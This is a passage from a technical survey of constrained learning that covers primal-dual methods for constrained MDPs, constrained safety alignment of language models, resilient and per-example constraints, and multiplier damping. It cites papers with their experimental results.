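If the policy has learned the best behavior for every multiplier, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one. The expected main reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far any reward can be from its required level. In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these targets.

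The drawback is that the system must keep measuring its rewards and adjusting its multipliers for as long as it operates. The requirements also hold only over long periods. That may be acceptable for a patrol robot that has neglected one area for an hour, but much less so when each lapse does lasting harm. Ordinary primal-dual training has the same long-run property if it keeps running, though it reacts more slowly. In the paper's simulation, the policy changed about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier had crossed the threshold.

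### Policies that settle down

In 2020, Dongsheng Ding and three co-authors wrote *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which includes a guarantee for discounted rewards that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe as analogous to theirs. Such guarantees apply to averages over training, so the policy can keep oscillating.

Ding then moved to the University of Pennsylvania and studied last-iterate convergence with Alejandro Ribeiro, a co-author of the 2019 theorem. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeat the warning that even the optimal multiplier does not turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. The mistaken belief that it does is known as the "scalarization fallacy". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that moves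 between states. They propose two methods that update the policy and the multiplier together, with the same step size.

One method adds a small bonus for entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness, and a quadratic term in the multiplier. The modified problem has a single solution. In the three-place problem, the bonus would favor the right policy when both multipliers equal 1, because that policy flips a fair coin at every step and so has the most entropy. Ding and colleagues prove that the method's policies approach an optimal one at a sublinear rate. They extend the result to approximate policies for large state spaces, provided the approximation error is small.

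The other method is "optimistic", meaning that each update uses a prediction of the next gradient. It converges linearly, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, although that factor depends on the problem and may be close to 1. With either method, training against a slightly stricter requirement can produce a final policy that fully meets the real one.

These results considerably weaken the case for updating multipliers after deployment, because a designer who can use one of the modified methods may get a single fixed policy instead. The theory still relies on strong duality over all policies, which requires the visit-frequency argument because the values are not concave in the policy. Later work, including *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), still cites the 2019 theorem.

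### Why language models are an easier case

Developers often align a language model by training it to produce responses that score well on a model of human preferences. The constrained version maximizes a helpfulness score while keeping the average harm of the responses below a limit. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) describe the limit on average harm as a relaxation of a limit on the harm of every response. They consider the stricter limit too hard to impose on a neural network.

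Another term in the objective, $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, discourages the new model from moving far from a reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term.

The constrained alignment problem is already convex over the space of all policies. Alignment methods usually treat a whole response as one action that does not affect the next prompt, so average scores are linear in the response probabilities and don't have to be rewritten in terms of visit frequencies. The KL divergence is convex. If some policy satisfies the constraints strictly, standard convex duality therefore gives a zero duality gap without the 2019 theorem.

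The KL term also removes ties. For any multiplier $\lambda$, exactly one policy maximizes the Lagrangian:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $h$ is its safety score minus the required level. Suppose the reference model gives a risky answer half the time and a safe answer otherwise. The risky answer scores 1 for helpfulness, the safe one scores 0, and at most 20% of answers may be risky. If $\beta=1$, a multiplier of about 2.39 on the share of risky answers brings that share to 20%. Without the KL term, a multiplier of 1 makes every mixture score the same, and any other value makes the model give only one of the two answers.

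A weak KL term makes the result very sensitive to the multiplier. With $\beta=0.1$, the right multiplier is about 1.14, and lowering it by 0.1 doubles the share of risky answers to about 40%. A unique solution may therefore still be hard to reach in practice.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the formula to avoid repeated training. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

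$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r+\lambda h}{\beta}\Big)\Big],$$

which depends only on responses from the reference model. Huang and colleagues collect these responses once, score them, find the multiplier that minimizes $D$, and then train the language model a single time on the combined score.

Their theorem covers errors in the scoring models. The final policy's objective falls short of the optimum in proportion to the error in the helpfulness scores, and its safety falls short of the requirement in proportion to the error in the safety scores. This result assumes that the truly optimal policy still meets the requirement according to the imperfect safety model, an assumption Du and colleagues call hard to verify. The theorem also applies only to the ideal policy given by the formula, not to the policy a trained network reaches.

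In experiments on a seven-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues set eight safety margins, from −1.4 to 5.4 points relative to the reference model. The trained models' measured safety followed the predictions closely and nearly met the required margins. They found that the number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable multiplier at reasonably large margins, but using fewer than 100 responses per prompt tended to make the multiplier too large.

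For strong duality, Huang and colleagues cite a 2022 journal article by the four researchers who proved the 2019 theorem. But they describe their own problem as convex, so the citation serves more to acknowledge related work by colleagues at the same university than to provide a step their argument needs.

Chamon's supervised theory has a more substantial role in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025), which bounds the parametrization error, the error that arises because a network cannot represent every policy. The paper gets strong duality from convex optimization and does not cite the 2019 theorem. Its "multi-shot" method returns to alternating between training the language model and updating the multiplier. This is guaranteed to come close to the constrained optimum, up to the parametrization error.

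The one-shot multiplier is right for an ideal policy, which a network may not reach. The multi-shot method can correct for this because it bases its updates on the network's actual behavior, but it has to train the model repeatedly.

*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to turn questions into database queries, divides the argument the same way. Its problem is convex over all response distributions but not over a network's weights. The paper assumes that the network can approximate any policy to within an error $\nu$ and proves that this error dominates the remaining gap. The argument closely resembles Chamon's treatment of parametrization, except that here convexity closes the gap over all response distributions.

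### Cheaper and steadier training

Du and colleagues reduce the number of models that constrained alignment requires. Standard methods train a helpfulness model, a harm model and the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids a separate scoring model by training the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It does not immediately extend to constraints, because people compare responses for helpfulness and harm separately, not for helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm.

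Du and colleagues solve this by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the resulting policy $\pi_r$ reveals the difference in helpfulness:

$$r(y)-r(y')=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}.$$

Once this difference is known, the harm comparisons are enough to train the final model at a given multiplier. The procedure needs two trained models instead of three.

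The method has proven bounds on both the loss of optimality and the constraint violation, which depend on how well the preference data cover the possible responses. A version that collects new comparisons during training removes this dependence. On tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, the method beat SACPO, an earlier two-model method, and performed about as well as the variant P-SACPO, which has no such guarantee. The main advances are therefore the theory and the memory saving, more than performance. The underlying problem is the same convex one, so the zero duality gap does not depend on Chamon's work here either.

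Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the constraint while the model generates text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) derives formulas for the policy and the multipliers from the same kind of duality, and here too the dual problem is strongly convex. An iterative search for the best multipliers would converge, but it takes too long to run during generation. State augmentation avoids this delay by making one small update at a time, but it controls only long-run averages.

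*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) returns to the problem of oscillation. Its example is a game in which one player changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but simultaneous gradient steps circle around it and slowly move outward. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, so after a thousand steps it is about 145 times its starting value.

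Their method adapts the optimistic updates that Ding and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning. If training can choose any distribution over responses, the last iterate converges to an optimal policy. When the policy is a neural network, the iterate converges to a neighborhood of the optimum whose size depends on estimation error and the network's limited expressiveness. Strong duality again follows from convexity and the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies every constraint.

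One assumption is much stronger than it looks. The reference model must give every possible response at least a fixed probability $p_{\min}$, which cannot exceed one divided by the number of responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, $p_{\min}$ is at most about $10^{-470}$. Even a bound this small keeps the KL terms finite, but any convergence rate that depended on $p_{\min}$ would be useless in practice.

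## Training neural networks under requirements in practice

*Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) describes constrained formulations as "less typical in ML practice" than fixed penalties, though not rare. The most direct users of Chamon's theorems are Chamon and his co-authors, and in several of their applications nobody knows beforehand what limits the constraints should set.

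### Limits that nobody knows in advance

People who train image classifiers usually rotate, shift or recolor some of the training images, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small rotation. The wrong transformations, or too many of them, lower accuracy. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) turned this practice into a requirement that the average loss on transformed images stay below a limit $\epsilon$. A short random search picks the transformations, favoring those on which the network has a high loss. Each step draws a random transformation and switches to it with a probability equal to the new loss divided by the old one, capped at 1.

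The multiplier $\mu$ controls how much the transformed images count. Minimizing the Lagrangian at a fixed $\mu$ is equivalent to ordinary training that transforms each image with probability $\mu/(1+\mu)$, so a multiplier of 0.25 means transforming one image in five. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one network reached 81.2% accuracy when trained with the new method and a wide range of transformations, against 79.9% with TrivialAugment, an earlier method. On photographs of house numbers, the new method was slightly less accurate.

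Hounie and colleagues rely on Chamon's duality bound. The bound does not guarantee that the final network satisfies the requirements, so they also rely on earlier experiments. They chose the limit $\epsilon$ by a grid search for the best cross-validation accuracy, which replaces the search over penalty weights with a search over limits. This search need not be very precise, because a wide range of limits gave better results than training without transformations.

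The 2023 paper lets training choose the limits. Each limit $c_i$ becomes $c_i+u_i$, and the objective gains a cost for the relaxations $u_i\ge 0$. If the cost is $\alpha\sum_i u_i^2$, training should settle where

$$2\alpha u_i=\mu_i.$$

The left side is the penalty for relaxing the limit slightly more, and the right side is the resulting reduction in the main loss. With $\alpha=2$, a requirement whose multiplier is 0.4 has its limit relaxed by 0.1, while one with a multiplier near zero hardly changes, so the requirements that are hardest to meet are relaxed most. The error bound closely follows the 2021 theorem, but strict feasibility is now a very mild condition, because a large enough relaxation makes almost any problem feasible.

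Hounie and colleagues tested resilient constraints on federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. The model's loss on each client's data had to stay close to the average over all clients, which is difficult for clients with many examples from rare classes. The researchers ranked clients by accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank. Accuracy was higher with relaxed limits than with fixed ones at between 77% and 94% of ranks, but at a few it was much lower, by as much as 23.3 percentage points. That is a bad result if the requirement was meant to protect the worst-off clients. A linear relaxation cost would turn the method back into a fixed penalty as long as no requirement had slack, so resilient constraints lie somewhere between requirements and preferences.

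Multipliers can also act on the structure of a network. In an equivariant network, transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way, so rotating a system of particles rotates their predicted positions. Strict equivariance can make training difficult, and real data often break the symmetry. In *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025) build each layer from an equivariant part plus $\gamma_i$ times an unrestricted part. Every $\gamma_i$ starts at 1, and the requirement is $\gamma_i=0$. Each layer's multiplier adds up the past values of $\gamma_i$, so the pressure toward equivariance grows as long as $\gamma_i$ stays positive.

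If training stops with the largest $\gamma_i$ at 0.01, the user can set every $\gamma_i$ to zero. For a four-layer network whose layers do not amplify differences between inputs, their theorem limits the resulting change in output to about 4% of the input's size. If each layer can double such differences, the limit rises to about a third of the input's size.

If $\gamma_i$ keeps oscillating, or settles only under continued pressure from its multiplier, the data probably lack the full symmetry. In that case, a second version of the algorithm uses a resilient limit to let the layer stay partly non-equivariant. Manolache and colleagues report better performance and robustness across four domains than with strictly equivariant networks or hand-designed relaxations.

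They appeal to constrained learning theory, but its main theorems concern average losses and require some slack, while the requirement $\gamma_i=0$ does not involve an average loss and leaves no slack. Deleting the unrestricted part is enough to satisfy it. The benefit comes from the path training takes to a symmetric network, which those theorems do not analyze.

Resilient constraints have since appeared in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which limits the error at each future time step, and in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), which requires each layer to reduce the loss by a set fraction. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (2024) uses constrained learning as its main tool. Other papers cite the theory without using it. In *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023), Peng, Giampouras and Vidal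 study how to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They observe that their problem becomes constrained learning if the application sets the limits, but leave constrained learning methods to future work.

### The case against fixed penalties

Outside Chamon's group, Ramirez and colleagues at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, make a broad case for constraints. In the May 2026 version of their position paper, they argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. The right penalty weight may not exist, as their cosine example shows, and if it does, finding it can take many training runs. A penalty also lets training sacrifice some of the requirement for better performance on the main task.

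Chamon's theory weakens the first argument when networks are large. Hounie and colleagues point out that constraints and penalties are equivalent in convex problems, and that a similar result holds in non-convex learning when the model is expressive enough. The position paper doesn't discuss this result. The argument about tuning is stronger, because the theory doesn't give the penalty weight in advance, and even with the right weight, good and bad models can tie on the penalized objective.

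As an illustration, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits that had to drop at least half of its weights. A penalty of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights in place, and a penalty of 1 left 25.3%. They needed five more runs, each halving the remaining range of penalties on a logarithmic scale, to reach 50.5%. They were reproducing an experiment by Jose Gallego-Posada and colleagues, whose work they cite for the claim that a constrained method needs only one run.

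This is better evidence about effort than about quality. The final model narrowly misses the stated target, which the previous model, with 46.9% of the weights, had met. Training accuracy was 99.99% with half of the weights and 99.97% with a quarter, although Ramirez and colleagues say that dropping too many weights hurts performance.

Their second experiment used 200 points, split evenly between two classes, and required the classifier to assign at least 70% of them to the first class. They tried 19 penalty weights from 0.0001 to 100. With 18 of them, the classifier either roughly ignored the requirement or put almost every point in the first class. With the other, it put 76% there. When they used multipliers instead, the share ended within a quarter of a percentage point of 70% for 15 of 19 step sizes over the same range. Accuracy was about 80%, the highest possible under the requirement.

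Part of this advantage comes from a technique that Andrew Cotter and colleagues published in 2019. The share of points in a class changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. The technique uses a smooth substitute to update the model and the true share to update the multiplier. A fixed penalty can use only the substitute, and Ramirez and colleagues note that a Lagrangian that used only the substitute would also miss the true requirement.

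The constrained method added little time per run. It took 5.68 seconds against 5.40 on the 200 points (5.2% more) and 8.30 minutes against 8.17 on the digits (1.6% more). Both differences are about the size of the variation between runs, and neither task resembles training a large model. Still, a multiplier update requires only the value of the constraint, which training often computes anyway. The seven penalized runs on the digits would take about 57 minutes.

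In their position paper, Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties are simple, often work well enough after moderate tuning, and suit goals that have no natural threshold. Constrained training can require more delicate tuning and more specialized software. A model that meets its requirements on the training data may also violate them on new data. Chamon's theorems address this last problem, but Ramirez and colleagues cite Cotter's group and earlier work from Mila for it.

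### Influence and parallel development

The position paper cites three sources for the idea of constrained learning: Cotter and colleagues, Gallego-Posada and colleagues, and a method for making language models safer. It cites neither the 2020 PACC paper nor the theorem for non-convex losses. It does cite three papers that Chamon co-wrote: Elenter and colleagues on the difficulty of solving constrained problems, and the invariance paper and a paper on adversarial robustness as examples of applications of multipliers.

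In the acknowledgments, the Mila group also thanks Elenter, Hounie and Ribeiro among the collaborators whose discussions shaped the ideas, though it gives most credit to the sparsity work with Gallego-Posada. Ramirez, Hounie, Elenter, Ribeiro and three others had already written *Feasible Learning* (2025) together. The Mila group's support for constrained learning is therefore not fully independent, but the group's main argument does not depend on Chamon's theorems.

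The basic algorithm predates both groups' work. Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa described alternating updates of this kind in 1958, and John Platt and Alan Barr analyzed their oscillations in 1987. Yatin Nandwani and colleagues presented a primal-dual method for deep networks at NeurIPS in 2019, a year before the PACC paper appeared at the same conference. They applied it to language tasks in which some combinations of labels break known rules.

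Ferdinando Fioretto and colleagues presented another version in September 2020 and applied it to problems such as predicting flows in power grids, where the predictions must respect physical limits. The invariance paper credits both Fioretto's group and Chamon's for its alternating updates. The dates make it unlikely that the PACC paper inspired Nandwani's or Fioretto's method.

The software was also developed separately from Chamon's work. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues wrote Cooper, a library that adds constrained training to the deep-learning framework PyTorch, and Cotter's group wrote a similar library for TensorFlow. An engineer can use either without knowing Chamon's work. Chamon and his co-authors mainly explained when multipliers should work for non-convex models trained on limited data.

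### Damping the oscillations

Many practitioners reduce oscillation by changing how they update the multipliers. If $g_t$ is the constraint violation at step $t$, the "optimistic" update is

$$\mu_{t+1}=\max\{0,\ \mu_t+\eta g_t+\omega(g_t-g_{t-1})\}.$$

Suppose that $\mu_t=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\omega=2$, and the violation has just fallen from 0.3 to 0.2. The ordinary update would raise the multiplier to 1.02, but the optimistic one lowers it to 0.82. Because the multiplier starts to fall before the model reaches the limit, the model is less likely to overshoot. Engineers use the same rule in control systems, where they call it proportional-integral (PI) control. The optimistic update worked well in deep-learning experiments but lacked convergence guarantees.

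Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, supplied them by connecting the rule to a method with known guarantees. For a requirement of the form $h=0$, the connection takes a few lines of algebra. Let $\nu_t=\mu_t-\omega h_{t-1}$. The optimistic update then becomes

$$\nu_{t+1}=\nu_t+\eta h_t,\qquad \mu_{t+1}=\nu_{t+1}+\omega h_t.$$

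The first equation is the ordinary multiplier update. The second gives the weight on the requirement's gradient in the next model update. An augmented Lagrangian with multiplier $\nu$ and quadratic term $\tfrac{\omega}{2}h^2$ would give the same weight, so the two methods generate the same sequence of models. For inequalities, the match is no longer exact because multipliers cannot be negative, but Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both methods can converge to the same solutions.

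With a large enough $\omega$ and suitable step sizes, optimistic training that starts near a well-behaved local solution converges to it at a linear rate. A larger $\omega$ dampens the oscillations more but can make the optimization ill-conditioned. The equivalence also requires a single first-order update of the model between multiplier updates. For training with several model updates or second-order methods, the paper recommends using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

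The "well-behaved" assumption includes a curvature condition like the one in AL-CoLe, and the result holds only locally. It gives a good reason to try optimistic updates, but does not guarantee that a large network will converge.

### Averages that hide bad cases

A limit on an average, such as the cap on harm in language-model alignment, lets easy cases offset hard ones. If 95 prompts are under the limit by 1 and 5 are over it by 19, the average still meets the limit.

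Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give every training example its own limit and multiplier, so a difficult example can gain weight without increasing the weight on easy ones. They use an augmented Lagrangian, optionally with resilient relaxations for outliers. They compared the method with average limits and fixed penalties on three tasks for small language models: ranking search passages, deciding when to call a software tool, and refusing unsafe requests. The table gives the average constraint value among the worst 5% of test cases. Lower is better, and each task has its own scale.

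| Training method | Passage ranking | Tool calling | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed penalty | 105 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Average limit | 120 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Limit on every example | 2.4 | 9.4 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger penalty removed the worst violations. Hounie and colleagues also say that individual limits gave a better average objective than average limits in all three tasks. Their results support this for ranking and safety, but in tool calling individual limits did slightly worse (7.5 against 7), a difference within the noise.

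In the safety task, the model with individual limits refused every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average limits or the other methods lowered the win rate by 9%. The model with individual limits was not completely safe on a different set of prompts, where a classifier judged 96% of its responses harmless.

Each multiplier belongs to a training example, so a new prompt has none. Hounie and colleagues do not prove how closely the solution from a finite sample matches the one for the full distribution. The evidence for improvement on unseen cases is experimental, but fairly convincing because they directly compared individual limits with average ones.

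Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead use a chance constraint, which limits the fraction of examples that may fail. They want to fine-tune a language model on a new task without eroding its safety training. In their main experiments, the log-probability of the safe response may fall by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples.

Counting failures again gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with the average of

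$$\max\{0,\ 1+10(d_i-0.1)\},$$

where $d_i$ is the fall in log-probability on example $i$. This expression exceeds 1 whenever $d_i$ exceeds 0.1, so keeping its average at or below 0.05 limits failures to 5% of the examples.

It also simplifies to $\max\{0,10d_i\}$. The average fall, with gains counted as zero, must therefore be at most 0.005. Unlike in an ordinary average, gains on easy examples cannot offset falls on hard ones. This is still a limit on an average loss, the kind of requirement that Chamon's framework covers, although the paper cites no work led by Chamon.

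At each step, their algorithm computes the ordinary fine-tuning update and, if that update would bring the model too close to violating the limit, makes the smallest correction that prevents this. It has no multiplier that builds up over time. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, so noise from small batches of data can still cause violations. The extra computation roughly doubles the time per step, a far higher overhead than the Mila group measured.

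Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method by mixing harmful exchanges into the fine-tuning data until they made up half of it. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 35% to 64%. With the constraint, the share was 36%. However, the constrained model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 17% to only 27%, compared with 63% after ordinary fine-tuning.

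None of the rival defenses in the main comparison limits the average safety loss, so the comparison does not isolate the chance constraint's contribution. The method's limit is relative to the starting model, so it also preserves that model's faults. In the same study, a Llama model gave harmful responses to 79% of test prompts before fine-tuning and 78% after constrained fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment.
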